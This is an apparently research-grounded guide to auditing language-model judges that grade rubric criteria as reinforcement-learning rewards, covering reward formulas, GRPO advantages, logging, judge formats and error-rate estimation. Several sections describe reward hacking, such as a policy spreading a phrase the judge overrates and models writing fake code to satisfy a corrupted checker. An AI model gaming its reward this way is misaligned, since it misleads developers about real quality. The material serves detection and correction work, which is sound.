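# Auditing language-model judges used as rewards: recording their reasoning, checking their scores against the rubric, and correcting what is wrong

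## How a judge's grades become a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scoring procedure can be an ordinary program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the code against tests. Medical advice, essays and research reports have no answer key, so developers now often use a second language model to grade each response against a written list of criteria. The model being trained learns from the second model's mistakes and from gaps in the list. Auditing the reward means looking for both.

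The model in training is the *policy*. The model that grades it is the *judge*, though some papers call it a verifier or a grader. The judge works from a *rubric*, a list of criteria with a weight for each. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, print one for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis. Recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours carries a weight of 5, explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first carries 4, and remarking on what the patient's base deficit indicates carries 2. For each criterion the judge gives a *verdict*, met or not met. (In some systems the judge compares two responses, and its verdict is the choice between them.)

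The judge may also write a *rationale*, an explanation of its verdict, but the rationale usually has no effect on the reward. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Grad2Reward* that earlier methods treat the judge as a black box and keep only its final verdict. In their own set-up, the judge outputs only "True" or "False". Training can therefore continue even when the judge reasons badly or records no reasoning.

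### Where the method came from

Before rubrics, rewards for open-ended tasks usually came from human preferences. People compared pairs of responses, and a reward model learned to predict which one they would prefer. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* explains that this method requires a large number of comparisons, gives developers little control over which qualities they reward, and lets the reward model base its scores on incidental features such as length and formatting. A rubric at least puts the standard in writing, so people can read and change it.

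The word "rubric" comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of rubrics in AI back to Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model chose the less harmful of two responses according to one of about ten written principles. Those choices trained a preference model, which supplied the reward. In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI dropped the preference model and used the judge's grades directly as the reward, with a separate rubric for each of roughly 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Wolfe describes how the approach then spread to creative writing, with a system called Rubicon, and to DR Tulu, an agent that searches for sources and writes long reports with citations. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals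 for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses such rubrics to train agents.

In early results, the best version in *Rubrics as Rewards* beat a judge that simply rated responses from 1 to 10 by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. But GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and that evaluation, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better answers and how much from answers fitted to GPT-4o-mini's grading. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, was up to 7%.

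### From verdicts to a reward

A positive weight marks something a response should do, and a negative weight something it should not do. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts like this:

**reward = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)**

The result always lies between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues use a simpler version. They intend every pitfall to be worded positively ("avoids misinformation") and give it a positive weight, so the numerator is just the total weight of the criteria met. They also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating. That version scored best in their tests, but it is harder to audit because the judge gives a single number, with no verdicts on individual criteria to check.

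An invented example illustrates the formula. A patient describes some symptoms, and the rubric has four criteria. The policy writes four responses of equal quality. Each identifies the likely cause and tells the patient to see a doctor within 48 hours, without saying why. None asks about other medicines, and none states a false dose. The judge grades three responses correctly but mistakenly credits the other with meeting criterion B.

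| Criterion | Weight | Correct verdict | Correct credit | Credit with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: identifies the likely cause | 5 | met | 5 | 5 |
| B: gives a time limit for seeing a doctor and a reason | 3 | not met | 0 | 3 |
| C: asks about other medicines | 2 | not met | 0 | 0 |
| D: states a false dose | −4 | not met (avoided) | 4 | 4 |
| **Reward** | | | **9/14 = 0.643** | **12/14 = 0.857** |

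The mistake is easy to make. The response satisfies only one of criterion B's two parts, but the judge treats the whole criterion as met.

### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 0.857 means little by itself, because the training algorithm works with comparisons. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm in this field, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes an *advantage* for each:

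**advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation**

The update then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely.

If the judge had graded all four responses correctly, every reward would be 0.643, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from this prompt. That would be the right outcome, since no response was better than another. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, notes that groups with equal rewards are common even when the checker is correct. With the mistake, the group mean is 0.696 and the standard deviation is 0.093. The response with the false credit gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, so the policy moves towards one response and away from three equally good ones.

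Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. When three responses in a group of four get the same reward and the fourth gets a higher one, the fourth's advantage is 1.73 however small the difference, so a wrong credit on a trivial criterion would have pushed the policy just as hard. In a group of 16, the size Gunjal and colleagues used, the higher-scoring response would get +3.87 and the others −0.26. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified the division as a source of bias in GRPO, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains that nearly unanimous groups get larger advantages than evenly split ones. Under Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, the four advantages would be +0.161 and three times −0.054. The effect would be more proportionate to the mistake but would still push the policy in the wrong direction.

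*OR Else* (2026) notes that conventions for the standard deviation differ, so anyone recomputing advantages from a training log needs to check which one the software uses. The figures above use the version that divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of responses. Dividing by one less than that number gives +1.50 and −0.50 for the same group.

### Quality, bias and noise

It helps to write the judge's score for a response as a sum:

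**score = true quality + bias + noise**

*Noise* is error unrelated to the response's content, and it may change direction if the same response is graded again. *Bias* is error that depends on the response or the prompt, so it recurs whenever the same feature appears. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between random and systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*.

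Subtracting the group mean removes any amount that all the scores in a group share. If the judge had wrongly credited B for all four responses, all four would have scored 0.857 and every advantage would again have been zero. Bias therefore affects the policy only when it differs between responses in the same group. We can't tell from the example whether its one mistake was bias or noise, and the advantages would be the same in either case. The difference matters over thousands of groups, where noise tends to average out and bias does not.

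Suppose first that the mistake was noise. In the next group, a different response gets undeserved credit, with different wording and structure, so the training updates largely cancel. Gupta and Joshi calculate the effect for a yes-or-no reward. If a judge accepts a fraction *a* of bad responses and rejects a fraction *b* of good ones, regardless of what those responses look like, the expected difference in reward between good and bad responses is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. With 10% of each error, the difference is four fifths of its original size and still favors good responses.

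Now suppose the judge credits B whenever a response contains the urgent phrase "within 48 hours, without fail", and one response in four uses it. That response gets +1.73, the phrase becomes more common, and the judge applies the same bias to the next group.

| Responses with the phrase | Advantage with it | Advantage without it | Mean reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.696 | 0.643 |
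| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.804 | 0.643 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | none left | 0.857 | 0.643 |

The mean reward has risen by 23%, from 0.696 to 0.857, but the responses are no better. This is *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its reward without improving at the task. By the end, every response in the group earns the same reward, so the group provides no training signal to correct the policy. The policy also won't learn to give the missing reason, because B already earns full credit without one. None of this requires intention on the policy's part, because training only selects among the responses it happens to write.

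Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic checker errors on sums of decimal numbers, where the right answer is always available. They trained two small models with a deliberately corrupted checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but left the final result about the same. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the policy got stuck at a mediocre level. When the trigger was "python" instead, the policy learned to write imitation code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. The "python" trigger did more damage because the fake code replaced the calculation, whereas "Certainly" could precede a correct one.

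The same experiments give a reason not to rely on a low error rate alone. In one version, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. In another, it accepted them on only one side, which halved the range and so produced fewer errors at the start. Training went worse with the one-sided checker, apparently because its errors consistently pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

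Arithmetic is very different from medical advice, and Egashira and colleagues leave rubric rewards to future work. Mahmoud and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a medical training run with a weak judge. Among newly credited criteria, the share that stronger judges unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that triggers the same process through biases planted in a rubric judge.

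Random errors in a judge's grades also harm training, because they only partly average out. A training run has a limited number of updates, and an update that rewards an answer credited by mistake is wasted. Gupta and Joshi report one study in which random errors lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model, when the researchers fixed the length of training and penalised the policy for drifting from its starting point.

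### Judge errors and rubric defects

In the example, the judge marked criterion B as "met" even though the criterion requires a reason and the response gives none. This is a *judge error*, a verdict that misapplies the rubric as written.

A different response might satisfy A, B and C, avoid D, and also advise the patient to stop taking a heart medicine. No criterion mentions stopping other medicines, so a perfect judge would award it 14/14. This error is a *rubric defect*, because the reward is wrong even though every verdict is correct.

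Besides missing a criterion, rubrics can word their criteria inconsistently. Gunjal and colleagues print two sample rubrics, each with a pitfall of weight −1. The medical pitfall reads, in essence, "does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection", so meeting it is a fault. The science pitfall reads "must not incorrectly assume" a certain point about solubility, so a response meets it by avoiding the error. Taken literally, the formula with negative weights would penalise the science response for being right. Giving all pitfalls positive weights would fix this but reward the medical response for omitting the risks. A judge might well guess what the writer meant and mark the criterion accordingly, and its technically wrong verdict would then hide the defect.

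The remedy depends on the type of error. Grading each response several times and averaging the scores reduces noise. A stronger judge reduces the part of the bias that comes from the judge. Neither corrects a defect in the rubric, because every grading uses the same rubric. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a better judge does not fix a misspecified rubric. With a very accurate judge, the policy may even learn the defect more efficiently.

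An audit therefore has to start with the individual criteria, because different responses can earn the same total score. In the example, a response that meets only A and avoids D earns 9/14, and so does one that meets B and C, avoids D and never identifies the cause of the symptoms. The auditor needs the verdict on each criterion, the passage of the response that is supposed to justify it, and the judge's rationale if there is one. A rationale that mentions the time limit but not the reason, for example, shows where the judge went wrong on B.

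Given what Egashira and colleagues found, counting the judge's errors is not enough. The auditor also has to check which features of a response make errors more likely and whether responses in the same group differ in those features, because advantages come from differences within a group. These checks have to continue during training. Almost all the error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected come from fixed sets of responses, but a policy in training keeps producing new responses, with more and more of whatever the judge overrates. The rubric also needs checking, since even close agreement between judge and rubric doesn't show that the higher-scoring response is better. To check that, someone has to compare the responses without using the rubric.

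## What to record, and how to set up the judge so the record can be checked

The log should contain an entry for every verdict, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the judgment. The training software needs only one number per response to update the policy, but if it discards everything that went into that number, an auditor can't check it after the run.

### The log entry

This entry records the mistaken verdict on criterion B in the medical example, with made-up identifiers and settings:

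```json
{
  "step": 420,
  "prompt_id": "med-0193",
  "response_id": "med-0193/420/2",
  "response": "... See a doctor within 48 hours, without fail. ...",
  "rubric_version": 3,
  "criterion": "B: gives a time limit for seeing a doctor and a reason",
  "weight": 3,
  "judge_model": "judge-20b, weights of 2026-10-02",
  "judge_prompt": "single-criterion-v5",
  "sampling": {"temperature": 0, "seed": 7},
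  "criteria_in_call": 1,
  "rationale": "The response says to see a doctor within 48 hours.",
  "verdict": true,
  "parsed": true,
  "reward": 0.857
}
```

A real entry would contain the whole response or point to it. A reader couldn't find the error from the reward of 0.857 alone, but can find it from even this short version, because the rationale mentions no reason.

| Field | What an auditor can do with it |
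|---|---|
| Training step | Compare early verdicts with late ones |
| Prompt and response identifiers | Reassemble each group and recompute the advantages |
| Full response | Judge it again, and look for features that go with errors |
| Rubric version, criterion, weight | Tell a judge error from a rubric defect, and compare versions of the rubric |
| Rationale | Check whether it supports the verdict |
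| Verdict | Compare it with a trusted label |
| Aggregate reward | Confirm that the software combined the verdicts correctly, and look for abnormal scores |
| Judge model and version, judge prompt | Repeat the judgment, or change one thing and see whether the verdict changes |
| Sampling settings | Separate noise from bias by grading again under the same conditions |
| Whether the output could be parsed | Separate failed gradings from criteria the response did not meet |

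The judge's exact version matters because hosted models can be shut down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, which customers could choose as a judge. After a shutdown, an auditor can't rerun the judge to repeat its verdicts and has only the log. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this problem, as long as the developer keeps the weights.

*Model Grading*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, warns that providers often set the default temperature, which controls randomness, above 0 and leave the seed unset. A judge may then pass a borderline answer in one run and fail it in the next. Setting the temperature to 0 makes this less common but doesn't always prevent it.

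### What Inspect and OpenAI's graders record

Inspect covers most of the fields in the table. For each model call, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists the model's name and role, the messages it received, the sampling settings, the output, any error, and whether the answer came from a cache. An auditor who grades a response five times needs to know about the cache, because reusing a stored answer gives the same grade each time. According to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, each score can include a reason code, free-form metadata, and an explanation, which can be the judge's full output. When several judges grade the same response, the metadata also keeps each one's vote.

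Inspect, a software package for evaluations, has no field for the training step or the rubric version in its records of model calls or scores. A developer who used it during training would have to add both to the metadata. Inspect's default judge prompts also contain a random code, new for every request, which makes it harder for a response to imitate the prompt's own markers. Because the code changes, the name of the prompt template is not enough to reproduce a judgment exactly, so the log has to keep the completed prompt.

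OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service, which lets customers train OpenAI's models, records less. OpenAI's *Graders* explains that the service asks a judge for a numerical result and a list of reasoning steps, each with a description and a conclusion. But the documented output of a grader test run has the reward, its components, the judge's name, token counts and a set of error flags, with no field for the reasoning steps, the rubric version or the training step. OpenAI acknowledged that customers needed better tools for detecting reward hacking during training, but it is now closing the service, and existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

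The two systems also treat unreadable judge output differently. OpenAI's score grader turns any non-numeric output into a score of 0. If that happened to one of the four equally good responses in the medical example, the other three would keep their correct reward of 0.643, but the fourth would get an advantage of −1.73, as if it were much worse. An error flag would let an auditor find the case later, but the policy would already have learned from it.

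Inspect leaves unreadable judge verdicts out of the average. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* treats an unreadable answer from the model under test as incorrect, but Inspect marks an unreadable verdict from the judge as "unscored", with the reason "grader_failed". It also counts the scored and unscored samples. In training, a developer could do something similar by asking the judge again and, if that fails too, dropping the response from its group. *SIGMA* (2026), a training method in which a model judges its own responses, also records an unreadable verdict as unreadable instead of counting it as a pass.

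A single yes-or-no field for whether parsing succeeded may hide formatting errors, because a program can often recover a verdict from badly formatted output. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, separately reports how often the judge follows the required format and how often the parser finds a valid verdict. Keeping the raw output lets an auditor check what the parser did.

### Testing three choices of format

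How the developer asks for a judgment affects both the record and the reward. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three choices: a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10; a rationale before the verdict, after it, or not at all; and one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once. They started with true/false verdicts, the rationale first and one criterion per call, then changed one choice at a time.

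They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with eight responses per prompt. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the larger GPT-OSS-20B. They trained each policy on medical or scientific questions and then gave it two tests in that field, which gives 16 comparisons for each choice. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the tests.

The quality of the judgments was a separate question, with eight settings (two policies, two judges, two fields). Zhang and colleagues measured:

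- **Accuracy:** how often the judge's verdict matched the majority of a reference panel of three stronger models. They also reported accuracy separately for criteria that the panel credited and criteria that it did not.
- **Consistency:** how often GPT-OSS-120B found that the rationale supported the verdict.
- **Repeatability:** how often the judge agreed with itself over five gradings of the same response.
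- **Robustness:** how often the verdict stayed the same when the prompt told the judge to be stricter or more lenient about evidence.

| Change of format | Test scores after training | Accuracy | Consistency | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating instead of true/false | higher in 10 of 16 | higher in 3 of 4 with the small judge, lower in 4 of 4 with the larger | lower in 7 of 8 | higher in 7 of 8 |
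| Verdict before rationale | best or joint best of three formats in 12 of 16 | best of three in 5 of 8 | higher than rationale-first in 7 of 8 | below verdict alone |
| All criteria in one call | higher in 6 of 16 | lower in 7 of 8 | much lower with the small judge, mixed with the larger | lower in 7 of 8 |

GPT-OSS-120B, from the same model family as the larger training judge, graded the final tests, was part of the reference panel and audited the rationales. Here, a "better" policy means one that a stronger judge scores higher against a rubric, and no doctors or scientists compared the answers.

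### True/false verdicts or ratings

The advantage of ratings came mostly from the larger judge. Training with its ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, compared with three of eight for the small judge. Yet the larger judge was less accurate with ratings in all four settings, so the less accurate format usually led to higher test scores.

Ten out of 16 is weak evidence, though. A fair coin gives at least ten heads in 16 tosses about 23% of the time, and these comparisons aren't independent, since each trained policy counts twice. Several differences are also smaller than the variation between repeated runs. In another check, with a 7-billion-parameter model as both policy and judge, ratings did better in three of four comparisons.

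The two measures can diverge because accuracy counts correct verdicts, while GRPO trains on differences in reward between responses in a group. For example, if one response gives the patient a time limit without a reason and another gives neither, both fail criterion B under a true/false rule. Both verdicts are correct, but both responses earn 0.643, so the policy learns nothing about time limits. A judge using ratings might give the first response 5 out of 10 on B, which would raise its reward to 0.75 and push the policy towards giving a time limit.

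Zhang and colleagues favor this explanation, noting that ratings reduced the share of response pairs with equal rewards in all eight settings. But their other results suggest that ties are only part of the explanation. With the small judge, putting the verdict before the rationale produced more ties in all four settings, yet it still led to higher scores in all eight comparisons.

The rating of 5 is hard to audit. The criterion requires both parts, so "true" is plainly wrong for a response that gives no reason, but nothing in the rubric determines whether that response deserves a 3 or a 5. The auditing model had to decide whether each rating was a reasonable summary of the rationale, which is a vaguer test than whether the rationale covers every required part.

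Ratings also score better on repeatability partly because of how the metric works. A one-point change in a rating lowers agreement by 0.1, while a flipped true/false verdict lowers it to zero. This scoring also makes the accuracy figures for the two formats hard to compare.

A developer can get finer rewards without giving up checkable verdicts by splitting B into two true/false criteria, one for the time limit and one for the reason. Another way is to use the judge's probabilities. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that reads one criterion and gives no written answer. The software compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

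**score = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))**

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.67. The reward can use this score, and the log can record the verdict as "met" because the score is at least 0.5. However, the score measures how strongly the judge favours "Yes", not how much of the criterion the response meets. This format also produces no rationale.

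### Rationale before or after the verdict

Putting the verdict before the rationale helped most with the small judge, where it gave the best or joint best policy in all eight comparisons, compared with four of eight for the larger judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a faulty rationale and then follow it to the wrong verdict, which can't happen if the verdict comes first.

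A rationale written after the verdict can't have influenced it, which limits what the rationale can tell an auditor. The judge may just be defending an answer it has already given. We would expect verdict-first judgments to be more consistent in that case, so their higher consistency doesn't show that the rationale gives the real grounds for the verdict. Verdict-first judges also gave credit more freely. They recognized more of the criteria that the panel credited, but they gave more incorrect credit, which a policy in training can exploit.

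Dropping the rationale gave the most repeatable verdicts, but it would leave the auditor with much less to examine. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests judges on individual criteria, also found that explicit reasoning made them more accurate. It seems sensible to keep a rationale, either before or after the verdict, to record which order the judge used, and to compare both orders on a sample before training starts.

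### One criterion per call or all at once

Judging all criteria in one call takes less compute, but it did worse on almost every measure. The small judge became more lenient at every position in the rubric, especially near the beginning and middle. An entry from a batched call should therefore also include the criterion's position. On scientific questions, the share of groups in which all eight responses got the same reward, and from which the policy therefore learned nothing, rose from 4.7% to 25.3% for one policy and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other. The larger judge was much less affected, and with the 7-billion-parameter model each format did better in two comparisons.

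Batching criteria into one call also leaves more verdicts without a rationale. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges supplied a rationale for 98.7% of verdicts when they judged criteria separately and for 90.0% when they judged them together. The lowest rate for any judge in joint calls was 75.6%.

The number of rules a judge is given at once can also affect its verdicts. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 conversations and up to 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In one conversation, a parent asks whether a 10-year-old can take melatonin, and the AI's response gives doses and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57.

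The researchers coded "yes, this is a violation" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. They called a judge inconsistent on a conversation when

**verdict on the whole list ≠ highest verdict on any single rule**

The share of inconsistent conversations rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57, depending on the judge.

Some of that growth could come from the measure itself. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 1% of single-rule checks, and those errors were independent, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 44% of conversations. The judge would then look inconsistent even if its verdict on the whole list were right. But Liao and colleagues also compared the violation rate for each rule separately, so false alarms could not add up across rules. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of rules had a significantly different violation rate when checked as part of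 the full list, and nearly all of those rates were lower.

A lower rate may be correct. Lawyers read a statute as a whole, and a judge given both "be thorough" and "be concise" may likewise be right to excuse a long answer. This argument is weaker for a rubric, because each criterion has its own weight and the formula adds them up separately. Judging criteria separately has also generally been more accurate when verdicts were compared with trusted labels, both in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and in *RubricEval*.

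An auditor can't find contradictions between a judge's overall verdict and its verdicts on individual rules by reading the log of a batched call. When the judges had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the rule verdicts and the overall verdict agreed almost perfectly. The contradictions appeared only when the same judge saw each rule alone.

Liao and colleagues tried several remedies:

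- **Prompting.** Requiring a verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two. Telling judges which rules outrank others also helped three and hurt two.
- **Training the judge.** They used GRPO to reward Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the whole list matched its own earlier verdicts on single rules. Inconsistency fell from 71% to 38%. This teaches the judge to agree with itself, so it would also learn any mistakes in the single-rule verdicts.
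- **Revising the rules.** An automated procedure rewrote the rules to make them less ambiguous. The two best versions out of ten made 18% and 21% of conversations consistent and made 4% inconsistent. Both added explicit priorities and exemptions, so a person has to check that the new rules still forbid what the old ones did.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also trains judges to match their own one-at-a-time judgments and reports better consistency across several datasets and model families. Liao and colleagues did not test whether a more consistent judge trains a better policy.

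### What to keep and what to sample

A run that goes once through 17,000 prompts, with eight responses per prompt and ten criteria per rubric, produces 136,000 responses and 1.36 million verdicts. At 500 bytes each, the rationales would take up about 0.7 gigabytes, so there is little reason to discard any. Every field in the table is worth keeping for every verdict. The log can store each response, rubric version and judge prompt once and refer to it by an identifier. UK AISI's *Log Files* reports that removing repeated messages and improving compression made typical logs of AI agents about ten times smaller.

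Complete records of the traffic between the training software and the judge take up more space, but a sample is enough. By default, Inspect keeps the first few calls to each model and every call that fails.

The larger expense is calling the judge. Judging one criterion at a time would take 1.36 million calls in this run, compared with 136,000 for whole rubrics, and each call has to include the response again. If the developer can afford it, separate judging is the better default, especially with a small judge. Otherwise, the developer can judge whole rubrics and re-judge a random 1% of the responses one criterion at a time, which would add 13,600 calls, or 10%. The sample should be drawn from the whole run, because the policy's responses change during training. Repeated gradings and checks by a reference panel can use the same sample.

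Some batched verdicts deserve a separate check whether or not they fall in the random sample:

- verdicts on criteria with large weights or on safety
- verdicts with no rationale
- verdicts that alone put one response ahead of its group, since a single higher score in a group of eight earns an advantage of +2.65

The auditor should keep these results apart from the random sample, because including them would distort the estimate of the overall error rate. The auditor should also draw a new random sample whenever the judge changes or the rubric becomes noticeably longer. If the judge is hosted, the auditor has to do all of this before the provider retires the model.

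## Checking verdicts against trusted labels

A log shows what the judge decided on every criterion, but not how often it was right. To measure that, the auditor needs correct verdicts for a sample of criteria, usually from people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts. Comparing the two sets gives the judge's error rates, which the auditor can use to correct the scores a developer reports.

### Drawing the sample

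Each item in the sample is one criterion applied to one response. The auditor sorts the logged verdicts into groups by verdict (met or not met), type of criterion and the response's total reward, then draws items at random from each group.

The sample should overrepresent high-reward responses. Training makes these responses more common, so mistakes in grading them do the most damage. They are also more likely to have received credit by mistake, because mistaken credit raises the reward.

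The number of labels depends on how precise the answer has to be. For 95% confidence:

**labels needed = 1.96² × share × (1 − share) ÷ margin²**

To estimate an overall error share of about 10% to within 3 percentage points, the auditor needs 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.03², or about 384 labels. If those labels are split evenly across four types of criterion, each type gets 96, and its margin grows to 6 points. To estimate how often the judge credits unmet criteria, the auditor can use only criteria that really are unmet. The formula also assumes independent items, but the judge's errors on the same response may be related, so it's safer to take one criterion per response.

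### Labelling the sample

Two people independently label every item. They see the prompt, the response and the criterion, but not the judge's verdict or rationale, the reward, or each other's labels.

The labellers need written rules. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) prints the rules used to build RuVerBench, a benchmark for judges. RuVerBench's labellers accepted paraphrases but required every mandatory part of a criterion. They searched the whole response for evidence and didn't count a stated plan to do something as doing it. When a criterion was too ambiguous to decide, they flagged it instead of guessing.

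The labellers also had to decide only whether the response met the criterion, not whether it was good, because otherwise a defect in the rubric would look like an error by the judge. Some criteria still need an expert. Any careful reader can tell whether a response asks about other medicines, but it may take a doctor to tell whether the response identifies the likely cause.

The auditor then checks how well the two people agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who guess will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

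**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each gave the same number of "met" labels as before but assigned them at random. Suppose each labeller finds that 5 of 100 responses meet criterion D, "states a false dose", but only one response is on both lists. They agree on 92 of the 100 responses, but chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, so kappa is only 0.16. Of the nine responses that at least one labeller marked as stating a false dose, which are the kind the criterion is meant to catch, they agree on only one.

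*Build an expert judge*, in Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, recommends a kappa of at least 0.61 between labellers. It makes sense to compute kappa separately for each type of criterion. A low value may mean that the labellers need training or that the criterion is unclear, and until the auditor finds out which, they can't use the labels to conclude that the judge is wrong.

Finally, the labellers or a third person settle each disagreement by rereading the response. This doesn't correct items on which both labellers made the same mistake. Rechecking a few of the items they agreed on would show how common such mistakes are.

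### Computing the error rates

Comparing the judge's verdicts with the final labels gives two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of met criteria that the judge credits, and *specificity* is the share of unmet criteria that it does not credit. The false-negative rate is 1 − sensitivity, and the false-positive rate, the share of unmet criteria that the judge credits, is 1 − specificity.

Because the auditor sampled some groups more heavily than others, each label needs a weight. Suppose the judge credits 600 of every 1,000 criteria in the log, and the auditor labels 300 credited and 100 uncredited ones:

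| Judge's verdict | Labels | Truly met | Truly not met | Each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 300 | 253 | 47 | 2 verdicts |
| Not met | 100 | 7 | 93 | 4 verdicts |

With the weights, sensitivity is 506 ÷ (506 + 28), or 0.95, and specificity is 372 ÷ (372 + 94), or 0.80. Without them, specificity would be 0.66, and the judge would look much more lenient than it is.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here about 0.87. It's more informative than plain accuracy when most verdicts are the same. In the coding part of RuVerBench, 83% of the criteria are met, so a judge that always answered "met" would have 83% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy, the same as guessing. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and also concluded that raw agreement overstates how well judges tell good from bad.

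For criteria with negative weights, false negatives inflate the reward and false positives lower it. If the judge overlooks a false dose, for example, the response gets four points it didn't earn. An auditor looking for inflated rewards should therefore report these criteria separately.

### How accurate judges are on RuVerBench

RuVerBench contains 2,458 cases, each with one response, one criterion and a human label. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The other 843 concern coding-agent transcripts, which record every message and tool call and average 49,400 tokens.

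Peng and colleagues gave a trial task to several professional labelling teams and hired the most accurate one for each field. A separate internal group relabelled everything without seeing the hired team's labels or any judge's verdicts. The two sets of labels agreed on 90.4% of cases (kappa 0.808), and the researchers rechecked every disagreement.

They then tested 18 judges, one criterion at a time. These are some of the balanced accuracies, averaged over four types of criterion in each field:

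| Judge | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judge in each field did about as well as an average human labeller. On coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 beat the internal group (86.2) but not the hired team (94.8). The comparison favours the humans, because wherever the two groups agreed, their answer counted as correct.

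Before labelling, Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were subjective, unverifiable or made up of several independent conditions, so real rubrics are probably harder to judge. They might have removed criterion B in the medical example, which requires both a time limit and a reason.

A judge can also be weaker on some criteria than its average suggests. GPT-OSS-20B, which is of a size that developers might well use in training, scored 80.0 on whether a coding agent did the requested task but 59.2 on whether it used its tools correctly. A coding agent trained with this judge would get a nearly useless reward for tool use.

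### What the judges got wrong

Peng and colleagues read the judges' mistakes and found two main types.

In *partial satisfaction* errors, the judge gives credit when only part of a criterion is met. One criterion required a table row to give a study's title, a statistical test and a measure of industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. The mistaken credit for criterion B is the same type of error.

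In *requirement expansion*, the judge adds a condition to the criterion. For example, one response met the criterion by describing GitHub's filter for code that matches public sources, but Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the response because it didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

Whether strict or lenient errors dominate depends on the judge and the task. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding transcripts, often treating optional steps as mandatory, but lenient on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. An auditor who finds a judge strict on one kind of task therefore can't assume it will be strict on another.

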